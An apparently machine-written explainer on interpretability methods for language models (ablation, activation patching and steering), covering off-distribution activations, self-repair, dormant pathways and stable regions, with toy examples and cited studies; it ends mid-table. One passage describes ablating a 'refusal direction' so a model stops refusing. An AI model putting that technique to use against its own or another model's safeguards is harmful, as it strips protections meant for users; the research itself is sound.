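# Off-distribution activations and self-repair in ablation, patching and steering experiments

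## What do ablation, patching and steering do, and what are they taken to show?

Ablation, activation patching and steering are methods for studying trained neural networks, chiefly large language models. In all three, a researcher runs the network on a text, changes some of the numbers it computes along the way, lets the computation continue, and compares the output with that of an undisturbed run. The methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that tries to reverse-engineer a network into parts and steps that a person can follow. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that even researchers who find candidate features by correlational means often use an intervention as the final test of whether a feature is meaningful.

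### The residual stream, components and logits

Almost all of this work concerns the transformer, the architecture of current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in the largest. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes the rest of the computation in terms of a *residual stream*. Each token position has its own stream, which starts as the token's initial vector, or embedding. Every layer computes its output from the current contents of the stream and adds it to the stream. Nothing else changes the stream, so at any depth it is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

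An attention layer consists of several *attention heads* that work in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the streams at its own and earlier positions and adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the stream at its own position. An *MLP layer* (for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time, so only heads move information from one token to another. The MLP layer multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get its output. Researchers call any part that adds its output to the stream a *component*, and the vector it outputs for a given input its *activation*. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and many of these experiments use, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

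After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales the final stream. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Newer models such as Llama 2 use RMSNorm, which, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain, omits the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries, σ. Multiplying the result by an unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives one score, a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. With $z^0$ for the embedding, $a^l$ and $m^l$ for the outputs of the attention and MLP layers at depth $l$, and $G$ for RMSNorm's learned scaling matrix, the logits are

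$$\pi = \frac{1}{\sigma(z^L)}\Big(z^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\big(a^l + m^l\big)\Big)\,G\,W_U .$$

The sum inside the brackets makes much of the later analysis possible. When σ is held fixed, each component adds a separate amount to every logit, so a researcher can calculate how much a given head raised the score of "Mary". Otherwise the separation is not exact, because σ depends on all the components together.

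### A running example: indirect object identification

Much of the literature tests its ideas on one small task, *indirect object identification* (IOI), in which the model has to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) analysed this task in GPT-2 small, using sentences generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Its main measure was the *logit difference*, the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. Over 100,000 sentences the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The average probability of the correct name was 49%, since the model also gives some probability to words other than the two names.

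The experiments need a second kind of prompt, which lacks the information the task depends on. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". It has the same grammar as the first prompt, but no name occurs twice, so there is no single right answer. Researchers call the first prompt clean and the second corrupted.

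A simple way to solve the task is to list the names in the sentence, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small does roughly this. At the second "John", duplicate token heads signal that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) pass that signal to the last position, where it shifts the attention of a third group, the name mover heads, away from "John". The name mover heads then copy the name they attend to, "Mary", into the output.

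### One operation with different replacement values

Ablation, patching and steering can share a single notation, which comes from the theory of causal inference. Write

$$M\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a')\big)$$

for the output of model $M$ on input $x$ when the researcher overwrites the activation $a$ with a new value $a'$. Everything upstream of $a$ stays as it was, and everything downstream recomputes from the altered stream. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, a paper from Google DeepMind, treat the whole transformer as a causal graph in this sense, with the prompt as the outside condition and the activations as the variables. An intervention cuts the arrows that lead into one variable and sets that variable by hand. They point out that the situation is almost the reverse of ordinary causal research. The causal graph of a network is known exactly, and experiments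 on it are cheap to run in any number. The difficulty is that its variables have no obvious meaning.

The three methods differ in $a'$:

- **Ablation** sets $a'$ to a value meant to carry none of the component's usual contribution. The common choices are a vector of zeros, the component's average over a dataset, and its value on some other input.
- **Activation patching** sets $a' = a(x')$, the value that the same component takes on a chosen second prompt $x'$.
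- **Steering** sets $a' = a + \alpha v$, where $a$ is usually the residual stream at some layer, $v$ is a direction and the coefficient $\alpha$ sets the size of the push.

A patching experiment on the IOI task takes three runs. First, the researcher runs GPT-2 small on the Gary, Nora and Naomi sentence and saves the output of one head, such as the tenth head in layer 9, which is one of the name mover heads. Next, the researcher runs the model on the John and Mary sentence to get the ordinary logit difference. The third run uses the John and Mary sentence again but replaces the head's output with the saved one, and the researcher records how much the logit difference changes.

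The terms "ablation" and "patching" overlap, and usage varies. The experiment just described is also an ablation with a value from another input (a *resample ablation*), and Miller and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) counts zero and mean ablation as kinds of patching. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a formal theory of such experiments, calls copying a value from one input into the run on another an *interchange intervention*. In practice, ablation and patching usually differ in purpose, with ablation meant to delete a contribution and patching meant to change one particular piece of information.

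Steering vectors usually come from a contrast too. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), $v$ is the stream on a prompt that represents the wanted property, such as love, minus the stream on a prompt that represents its opposite. A common variant averages over many prompts on each side. *Steering Awareness* (2025) computes a concept vector by taking the activation on a request to talk about the concept and subtracting the average over 152 neutral words. It then adds the vector about two-thirds of the way through the model, at the last token of the prompt.

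### Total, direct and indirect effect

An edited activation can change the output directly, because the residual stream carries the new value to the logits, and indirectly, through every later component that takes its input from the stream. McGrath and colleagues separate these paths with three definitions. Let $Z$ be the edited variable, with natural value $z$ and new value $z'$; $Y$ the output, here a logit; and $u$ the prompt. Let $M$ now stand for all the variables between $Z$ and $Y$.

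$$TE = Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z=z')) - Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z=z))$$

$$DE = Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z=z', M=m(u))) - Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z=z))$$

$$IE = Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z=z, M=\tilde m)) - Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z=z))$$

An ordinary ablation measures the *total effect* of an edit, since every later component can respond to it. To measure the *direct effect*, the researcher makes the same edit but holds all other components at the values $m(u)$ they had in the undisturbed run. To measure the *indirect effect*, the researcher leaves the component at its natural value and sets the others to the values $\tilde m$ they take under the ablation.

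A network with two components shows how much these can differ. Suppose component A writes 2 to the logit on the clean prompt, the ablation replaces this with 0, and component B computes its output from A's output alone. The logit is the sum of their outputs. The table gives four possible rules for B, the last two adapted from a toy model in McGrath and colleagues.

| What B writes | Logit, clean run | Logit, A ablated | Total | Direct | Indirect |
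|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 (ignores A) | 3 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Half of A's output (builds on A) | 3 | 0 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 minus A's output (fills in for A) | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Minus A's output (cancels A) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | +2 |

A's direct effect is −2 in every row because A's contribution does not change. The total effect ranges from −3 to 0, depending on what B does. If B's contribution does not depend on A, the total and direct effects are equal. If B contributes more when A is present, ablating A also removes part of B's contribution, so the total effect is larger in magnitude than the direct effect. The total effect is zero if B cancels whatever A writes or compensates for the loss of A. McGrath and colleagues call such compensation by a later attention layer the hydra effect. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total in this toy example because the logit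 is a plain sum. They need not add up in a transformer, because the final normalisation rescales all the contributions together.

Researchers usually calculate a component's direct effect from the formula for the logits. With σ frozen, replacing an attention layer's output $a$ by $\tilde a$ changes the logits directly by $(\tilde a - a)\,G\,W_U/\sigma$. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes a component's direct effect on a prediction as how far its output points in the direction that raises the correct next token's logit. Components at earlier token positions, such as the duplicate token heads in the IOI task, have no direct effect on the next-word prediction, because their output has to pass through some attention head to reach the last position.

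Wang and colleagues instead used *path patching*, in which a head's new value travels only along chosen paths and all other heads keep their old outputs. They count paths through the residual stream and the MLP layers as direct, so their direct effect includes slightly more than that of McGrath and colleagues. Patching the direct paths from three heads in layers 9 and 10, the name mover heads, reduced the logit difference most.

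### Circuits and faithfulness

Researchers often intervene on single components to find a *circuit*, a subset of components and connections that they claim is responsible for some behaviour. The IOI circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes and includes 1.1% of the model's pairs of head and token position.

Researchers test a circuit $C$ by ablating everything outside it. The circuit's output on input $x$ is $M(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = \tilde a))$, where every activation $a$ outside $C$ is set to its ablation value $\tilde a$. *Faithfulness* is how well this ablated model reproduces the full model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues replaced the heads outside the circuit with their averages over three-name sentences built on the same template, to preserve grammatical information while removing information about names. They left all MLP layers in place. The circuit's average logit difference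 was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, or 87% of it. Miller and colleagues measure faithfulness as the percentage of the logit difference that the circuit recovers on each prompt.

### What each method is taken to show

Researchers usually use ablation to judge whether a component is necessary. If ablating the S-inhibition heads makes the logit difference collapse, they conclude that the model needs those heads for the IOI task, and if nothing changes, they conclude that it does not. McGrath and colleagues observe that a loss of performance under ablation seems like a reasonable definition of importance.

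Patching supports a narrower claim, that a component carries a specific piece of information, and which piece depends on the second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching activations from an Italian version of the sentence locates where the model represents the language of the prompt, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where it handles the landmark. In the IOI task, if the second prompt swaps the two names in the opening clause and makes Mary the giver, the right answer changes from "Mary" to "John" but is still the second name in the sentence. Patching from that prompt traces which name is the answer but not its position. The three-name prompt changes all the names and removes the repetition, so it picks out every component that depends on either. The direction of copying also matters. Copying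 a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the clean value was necessary for the behaviour, while copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

If steering a model by adding a direction to the stream makes its text more loving, or makes it refuse a request, researchers conclude that the direction controls that behaviour, and often that the model uses it to represent the corresponding concept. Ablation can also target a direction instead of a whole component. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) defines both operations on the same hidden state $\mathbf{x}$ and unit direction $\mathbf{r}$. Steering adds a multiple of $\mathbf{r}$. Ablation subtracts $(\mathbf{x}^{\top}\mathbf{r})\,\mathbf{r}$, the part of the state that lies along $\mathbf{r}$, and rescales the remainder to the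 state's original length. Researchers can then test whether removing a direction stops the model refusing and whether adding the same direction makes it refuse.

### Two shared assumptions

All of these conclusions are about the ordinary model running on ordinary text, but the measurements come from an altered model. Getting from the measurements to the conclusions takes two assumptions.

One premise of these experiments is that the later layers process the edited state as they would a normal one. Grant and colleagues word it as "counterfactual model states created by interventions are realistic for the target model", and add that it often goes untested. Suppose the logit difference drops after an ablation, and the researcher concludes that this is because the component's information is missing. That inference fails if no real text would produce the replacement vector, or its combination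 with the rest of the stream, and the later layers were never trained to handle it. The drop might then reflect the strangeness of the state. Steering relies on a slightly different form of this premise, since a direction that changes behaviour when a researcher adds a large multiple of it may play no part in the model's behaviour at the sizes that occur naturally.

The other assumption is that the later layers keep the roles they had. Some downstream change is expected and doesn't violate the assumption. If the S-inhibition heads stop supplying their signal, the name mover heads will attend to the wrong name, and the resulting error is a fair measure of how much the signal contributed. The assumption fails when a later component does a job in the edited run that it doesn't do in the normal one. In the two-component network where B fills in for A, the logit stays at 2 when A is removed. A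 researcher who relied on this assumption would conclude that the network doesn't use A, although A supplies the whole logit in the normal run.

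## Do interventions create activations the model never produces, and when does that matter?

An activation is *off-distribution* if the model doesn't produce it on any natural input. The assumption that later layers process an edited activation like a normal one is most plausible when some natural input could have produced it.

The definition is hard to apply literally. A residual-stream activation in Llama 3 8B is a vector of 4,096 numbers, and researchers can record only a finite sample of these vectors. Almost every new vector, even one from real text, differs from every vector in the sample. Researchers therefore compare an edited activation's distance from natural activations with the distances between natural activations.

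The problem that ablation raises for activations arose earlier for inputs. To find out which words a text classifier relied on, researchers deleted some of them and checked whether the prediction changed. A sentence with words deleted is unlike the classifier's training data, so a changed prediction may reflect either the lost information or the unusual input. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) addresses this problem for explanations that rank the parts of an input by importance.

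### How researchers measure the distance

The simplest measure is the distance from the edited vector to the nearest natural activation in the sample. It doesn't account for direction, which matters because a step in a direction where natural activations vary a lot is less unusual than an equally long step in one where they hardly vary.

A local principal-component distance, one of several measures in the work of Grant and colleagues, does take direction into account. For each natural activation $x_i$, the researcher finds its nearest neighbours and the few directions that explain at least 95% of the variance among them. These directions span a flat patch that approximates the natural set around $x_i$. If $P_i$ is the projection onto the patch, the distance of an edited vector $v$ is the part of $v - x_i$ that sticks out of the patch, for whichever $x_i$ makes it smallest:

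$$D_{PCA}(v) = \min_{i}\,\big\|(I-P_i)(v-x_i)\big\|_2 .$$

This measure can also miss off-distribution activations. A vector far beyond every natural activation can score close to zero if it lies along a direction in which natural activations vary.

Earth Mover's Distance (EMD) compares two whole sets. For $N$ natural vectors $h_i$ and $N$ edited vectors $\hat h_j$, it is the average distance between partners under the pairing $\pi$ that makes this average smallest:

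$$\mathrm{EMD} = \min_{\pi}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|h_i-\hat h_{\pi(i)}\big\|_2 .$$

EMD can detect when an intervention sends every input to the same natural vector. The other two measures don't detect this because each edited point is natural, even though the set as a whole is not.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (models that score other models' answers), automatically flags suspicious patches. It fits a mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to each component's natural activations, computes the Mahalanobis distance $\sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$ of the patched activation $a$, and flags values above 2. That threshold looks too low for large vectors. In a 768-dimensional Gaussian, which matches the width of GPT-2 small, a typical point has a distance of about $\sqrt{768}$, or 28. Unless the library rescales the distance, it will flag nearly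 all natural activations too.

### Natural parts can be unnatural together

Coordinate patching copies some entries of an activation from one run into another and leaves the rest unchanged. Grant and colleagues prove that some of these patches must produce activations outside the natural set, even though every entry comes from a natural activation.

Suppose the natural activations of some class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Taking the first entry from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ from the centre and so outside the disc. Each entry is natural by itself, but inside the disc a first entry near 1 always comes with a second entry near 0. A patch that takes its first entry from $u$ and its second from $v$ lands outside whenever $u_1^2 + v_2^2 > 1$. For $u$ and $v$ chosen uniformly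 at random from the disc, this happens about one time in ten.

The result generalizes to other shapes and any number of dimensions. Suppose patching a value from one member of a set into another always gives a member of the set. Let $t_1, \dots, t_d$ be any values such that each $t_i$ occurs in position $i$ of some member. We can start from a member with $t_1$ in the first position, patch in $t_2$ from a member that has it in the second position, and continue to position $d$. Every step stays in the set, so $(t_1, \dots, t_d)$ belongs to it. The set must therefore contain every combination of values that occur separately in their positions. Among convex sets, only a box with sides parallel to the axes has this property. A ball or a tilted ellipse does not, so patching between some two of its members gives a vector outside it.

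The proof shows that such pairs exist, but not how common they are in a real model or how far they are from the natural set. The same reasoning applies to whole components as well as single entries. A researcher who resample-ablates one duplicate token head in the IOI task replaces the head's output with the one it produced on the sentence about Gary, Nora and Naomi. The other heads keep their outputs from a sentence in which "John" occurs twice, and there may be no sentence that produces this combination.

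Moving along a straight line between natural activations can have a similar result. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies last-layer activations of a language model whose next-token predictions follow a normal distribution over numbers. The researchers steered from a set of activations that gave predictions with mean 300 and standard deviation 100 toward a set that gave mean 700 and the same standard deviation, aiming for a mean of 500. The natural activations for the means in between lie on a curve, so the straight path left the natural set. When the steered predictions reached a mean of 500, their variance was much too large.

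### How far common methods stray

Grant and colleagues measured divergence for three common methods:

- **Mean-difference patching** adds the difference between the average activations under two conditions. They repeated an experiment on how models link entities to their attributes in Llama 3 8B Instruct, with 100 contexts and four token positions.
- **Sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstruction** replaces an activation with a copy rebuilt from a small number of learned features. They compared 2,000 rebuilt vectors from layer 25 of the same model with the same number of natural ones.
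- **Boundless DAS** learns which subspace of an activation holds a given variable, including how large the subspace is, and then swaps that part between inputs. They used a 7-billion-parameter model on a price-tagging task, with 1,000 vectors.

In all three cases, the EMD between edited and natural vectors was larger than the baseline EMD between two sets of natural vectors. The paper plots these distances but doesn't give their values. It illustrates mean-difference patching at layer 10, where the EMD was smallest, so the visible separation there is not a hand-picked bad case. Grant and colleagues stress that the measurements establish only that divergence is present, and that the methods' conclusions may still be right.

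They do give numbers for a small synthetic task, in which they know the two dimensions that determine the class. DAS interventions had an EMD of 0.032 along those dimensions, compared with 0.007 for a variant whose training penalised divergence. Both methods produced the intended class more than 99% of the time, so the difference did not show up in the success rate. In another version of the task, they trained DAS on one group of four classes and tested it on another. Across 30 trained alignments, those with higher divergence in training tended to have lower accuracy on the new classes ($R^2 = 0.73$). But the alignments came from three different training objectives, which may explain part of the correlation.

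Whether an edit looks abnormal can also depend on the baseline. Earlier work had suggested that SAE reconstruction errors have a pathologically large effect on a model's predictions. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, compared the errors with improved baseline perturbations and found that their effect no longer stood out.

### Harmless divergence

Some changes to an activation make no difference to what follows. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it lies in the *behavioural null-space*. For a function $\psi$, usually all the layers after the edit, and a set $X$ of activations, this is the set of vectors that can be added to any member of $X$ without changing the result:

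$$\mathcal N(\psi, X) = \{\,v : \psi(x+v)=\psi(x)\ \text{for all}\ x\in X\,\}.$$

A small example comes from Grant and colleagues' conference slides. Let the next operation be multiplication by the matrix

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding $v = (1, 1)$ to an activation doesn't change its product with $W$, because $Wv = (0, 0)$. For example, $W$ maps both (3, 1) and (4, 2) to (2, 4). If natural activations never include (4, 2), changing (3, 1) to (4, 2) is an off-distribution edit, but everything after the multiplication stays the same.

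Whether the edit is harmless still depends on the claim. The claim that this layer outputs (2, 4) is true in both runs. But a researcher who studies the individual weights will see the first row add 3 and −1 in one run and 4 and −2 in the other, and could draw a false conclusion about how the layer computes its output.

Grant and colleagues suggest a practical test for cases where all harmless divergence lies in the null-space. The researcher projects the edited vector onto a flat patch fitted to its nearest natural neighbours, takes the remainder as the divergence, and adds it to many natural activations to check that the output never changes by more than a chosen tolerance. The test is limited by the set of activations it covers.

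### Pernicious divergence

A divergence is pernicious when it undermines the claim under test. One way this happens is through a *hidden pathway*, a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on all natural inputs but becomes active and affects the output under an intervention. Grant and colleagues construct a network in which mean-difference patching does this. Three hidden units each take a weighted sum of a four-number activation $h$, add an offset, and output the result if it is positive and zero otherwise:

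- unit 1 computes $0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5$
- unit 2 computes $h_2 - 0.5$
- unit 3 computes $h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4$

The network assigns an input to class A if the sum of the three outputs is above zero. Each class has two natural activations. The intervention adds the class A average minus the class B average, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class B activations.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
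|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network classifies both patched activations as class A, so the experiment appears to succeed. In case 2 the change runs through unit 1, which natural class A inputs also use. In case 1 it runs entirely through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input, so a researcher who looked only at the classifications would attribute to the network a mechanism it doesn't use on natural inputs.

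Grant and colleagues add that projecting the patched vector onto the natural class A activations and the mixtures between them removes the flip, and they take this as confirmation that the flip was an artefact. In this example the check is weaker than it seems, because projection also removes the flip in case 2, where no hidden unit was involved. Both patched vectors project to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two class A activations, and the network gives that average a sum of zero.

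An intervention can also disturb a natural mechanism whose effects normally cancel out. In another of their examples, the output is $h_1 - h_2 + 0.5h_3 + 0.5h_4$, and $h_1$ equals $h_2$ on all natural inputs, so the two cancel. The activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Copying only $h_2$ from the second into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and an output of −1, the same as the source's. This makes $h_2$ appear to determine the output, although only $h_3$ and $h_4$ do on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical models. Researchers disagree about how often real interventions work through pathways of this kind.

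The other kind of pernicious divergence is a *dormant change of behaviour*, where an edit looks safe in the contexts a researcher tests but alters the output in others. Grant and colleagues add a final layer to the three-unit network, with a context value $c$ and a third class, C. After the case 1 patch, classes A and B tie at 0.25, which the paper counts as A, and class C scores $c - 0.5$, so the patched network switches to class C once $c$ exceeds 0.75. On natural activations, the same matrices produce class C only when $c$ exceeds 1.25 (the paper's text gives 1). A researcher who tested the patch only at values of $c$ below 0.75 would miss the change.

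### Why harm depends on the claim

The same edited run can support one conclusion and mislead about another. Grant and colleagues distinguish the claim to have found *a* computational pathway that does some job from the claim to have found *the* pathway that does it. In the three-unit network, the case 1 patch shows that a route through unit 3 can produce class A, but not that the network takes this route on class A inputs. Steering that only aims to change what a model writes may do everything its user wanted even if it works through a hidden pathway.

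This makes a purely numerical classification difficult. *reward-lens* labels an off-distribution patch harmless if its effect is below 10% of the original difference between the two responses being compared, and pernicious otherwise. But a patch can have a large effect because the component matters, and a dormant change can have no effect on the prompts tested. The library's documentation also credits Grant and colleagues with finding that a non-trivial fraction of large patch effects are spurious, but their paper did not measure this. Grant and colleagues say they have no principled way to classify harmful divergence for an arbitrary claim.

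### Stable regions in the residual stream

Experiments on real language models give some reason to worry less about moderate departures. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They recorded the residual stream after the first layer at the last token of two prompts. In the first prompt's run, they replaced the activation at that position with a blend of the two, going from the first prompt's activation to the second's in 50 steps, and measured how far the final residual stream moved from its original value.

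For dissimilar prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" as the last word, the output hardly changed at the beginning of the path, jumped near the middle and then hardly changed again. For prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost linearly. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the stream divides into *stable regions*, within which the output is insensitive to small changes, and that similar prompts share a region. They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books. The jump was sharper in larger models, sharpened over the course of training, and was absent in models with random weights. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

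A vector 20% of the way from one prompt's activation to an unrelated prompt's is probably one that no text produces, yet the model's output stays close to the first prompt's. Many off-distribution activations may therefore be harmless for claims about the output, but this stability does less to protect claims about the mechanism. In Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of the last layer's MLP gates (numbers that scale the units' outputs) switched sign between the two ends of a path that crossed a single region boundary. Some of them may have switched at the boundary itself, but the count suggests that the internal computation can change considerably while the output stays the same.

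Stable regions also make it harder to interpret experiments that find no effect. If a patch moves the residual stream only part of the way toward the region's boundary, the output barely changes even when the component carries relevant information.

The resistance to change varies with direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations at layer 2 toward a chosen direction without changing their length, and recorded the angle at which the response near the end of the model passed a threshold. Their main directions came from contrasts between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and they also tried blends of two directions. If $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the threshold angles for two pure directions, and $\varphi$ sets the proportions of a blend, the threshold angle $\alpha$ of the blend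 fits

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^{p}+\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^{p}=1 .$$

With $p = 2$, the pure directions have no special status. With $p$ above 2, a blend needs a larger push than the pure directions would suggest. Across six models, including Gemma-2-9B, $p$ was about 2.3 for the contrast directions and about 2 for random ones. At $p = 2.3$, an even blend of two equally sensitive directions needs a push only about 5% larger than either direction alone. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for wealth and gender also produced a stronger response than random directions of the same size, so a random-vector control may understate how much an edit along a meaningful direction disturbs the model.

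*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, Goodfire, 2026) tests whether later layers process artificial activations as they do natural ones. The experiments used two close imitations of natural activations from Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. "Shuffled" activations took each entry from a different natural activation, which amounts to coordinate patching from thousands of sources. The others were sampled from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as natural activations. Natural activations generally grow in length as they pass through the layers, but the imitations shrank at many layers. At the best layers, growth alone separated natural activations from Gaussian ones almost perfectly, with AUROC scores of 0.965 to 0.997 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The shuffled activations were even easier to distinguish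 from natural ones.

Gaussian imitations have natural Mahalanobis distances by construction, but the next layers still process them differently from natural activations. A patched activation can therefore pass a distance test without being natural.

As the imitations passed through more layers, their growth approached the natural rate. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction, with the layers moving a strange state back toward natural ones. A return to normal growth doesn't show that the state has regained natural content. Several of the experiments also removed almost all of the context to isolate the MLP layers. If the interpretation is right, later layers in ablation and patching experiments make an edited run look more ordinary and also shrink the effect the researcher is trying to measure.

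## Can an intervention give the right answer through a pathway the model does not use?

Grant and colleagues designed their three-unit network by hand to show that a patch can produce the right class through a unit that no natural input activates. Two years earlier, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had reported a similar effect in GPT-2. Their experiments use *subspace patching*, which copies only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. If $v$ is that direction, with length 1, and $a_A$ and $a_B$ are a component's activations on prompts A and B, patching from A into B gives

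$$a_B' = a_B + (v^\top a_A - v^\top a_B)\,v .$$

Researchers patch single directions because one component can carry several pieces of information. If patching along $v$ makes the model respond to prompt B as though that prompt had some feature of prompt A, they usually conclude that the model represents the feature along $v$.

### How a patch can activate a dormant direction

The patch can work only if activations on the two prompts differ along $v$ and later layers respond to changes along $v$. Makelov and colleagues point out that $v$ can be a mixture of two unrelated directions, each of which meets only one of these conditions.

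Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The *disconnected* number differs between prompts, but later layers ignore it. The *dormant* number is 0 on every prompt, but later layers would respond if it changed. The output equals the dormant number. Prompt A gives the activation (−1, 0) and prompt B gives (1, 0).

| What the researcher patches from A into B | Resulting activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
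| Nothing | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activation | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The disconnected number | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The dormant number | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ | (0, −1) | −1 |

In the last row, the projection on the diagonal is $-1/\sqrt2$ for A and $1/\sqrt2$ for B. The patch therefore moves B's activation by $-\sqrt2$ along the diagonal, a step of (−1, −1), to (0, −1). The prompts differ only in the number that has no effect, but the diagonal step transfers half of that difference to the number that does have an effect.

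If $v$ is at an angle $\alpha$ to the disconnected direction, and the prompts differ by $\Delta$ along that direction, the patch changes the activation along the dormant direction by $\Delta\cos\alpha\sin\alpha$. This change is largest at 45 degrees, so a search for the strongest such patch finds a $v$ with equal parts of the disconnected and dormant directions.

The size of the edit doesn't show whether it activates a dormant pathway. The step (−1, −1) has a length of 1.41, while the full difference between the two activations has a length of 2. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that in general a patch along one direction is never longer than the difference between the two natural activations, so it can activate a dormant pathway while staying within the scale of natural states.

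Such a patch can reproduce the right answer exactly. Makelov and colleagues construct a network that turns an input $x$ into the hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the middle number plus the last, which equals $x$. The last number carries the signal, the first is disconnected from the output, and the middle one is dormant. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in activations from a run on 5. Patching the last number gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the direction that weights the first two numbers equally gives (3, 2, 1) and again an output of 5. The network produces neither state on any input, so checking the outputs or whether the states are natural doesn't distinguish the two patches.

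### The effect in GPT-2

MLP layers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden units, and the output matrix maps them to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. The matrix therefore has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions, and changes to the hidden layer within that space have no effect on anything later in the model. The hidden units still vary with the information in the stream, whether or not the MLP layer uses it.

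In the IOI task, the signal that passes from the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 to the name mover heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0) mainly concerns whether the repeated name came first or second. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues looked for the signal with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to train a direction so that patching along it has a hypothesized effect on the output. Here, the patch should make the model choose the other name when the two prompts list the names in opposite orders. They trained one direction in the MLP's hidden units and another in the residual stream after layer 8, and tested each on held-out names and sentence templates.

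The table gives the average decrease in the logit difference, as a percentage of its original value, and the share of patches after which the model output the other name.

| Location | What they patched | Decrease in logit difference | Answer switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, layer 8 | Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, layer 8 | Trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, layer 8 | Trained direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
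| Residual stream | Whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream | Trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream | Trained direction without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

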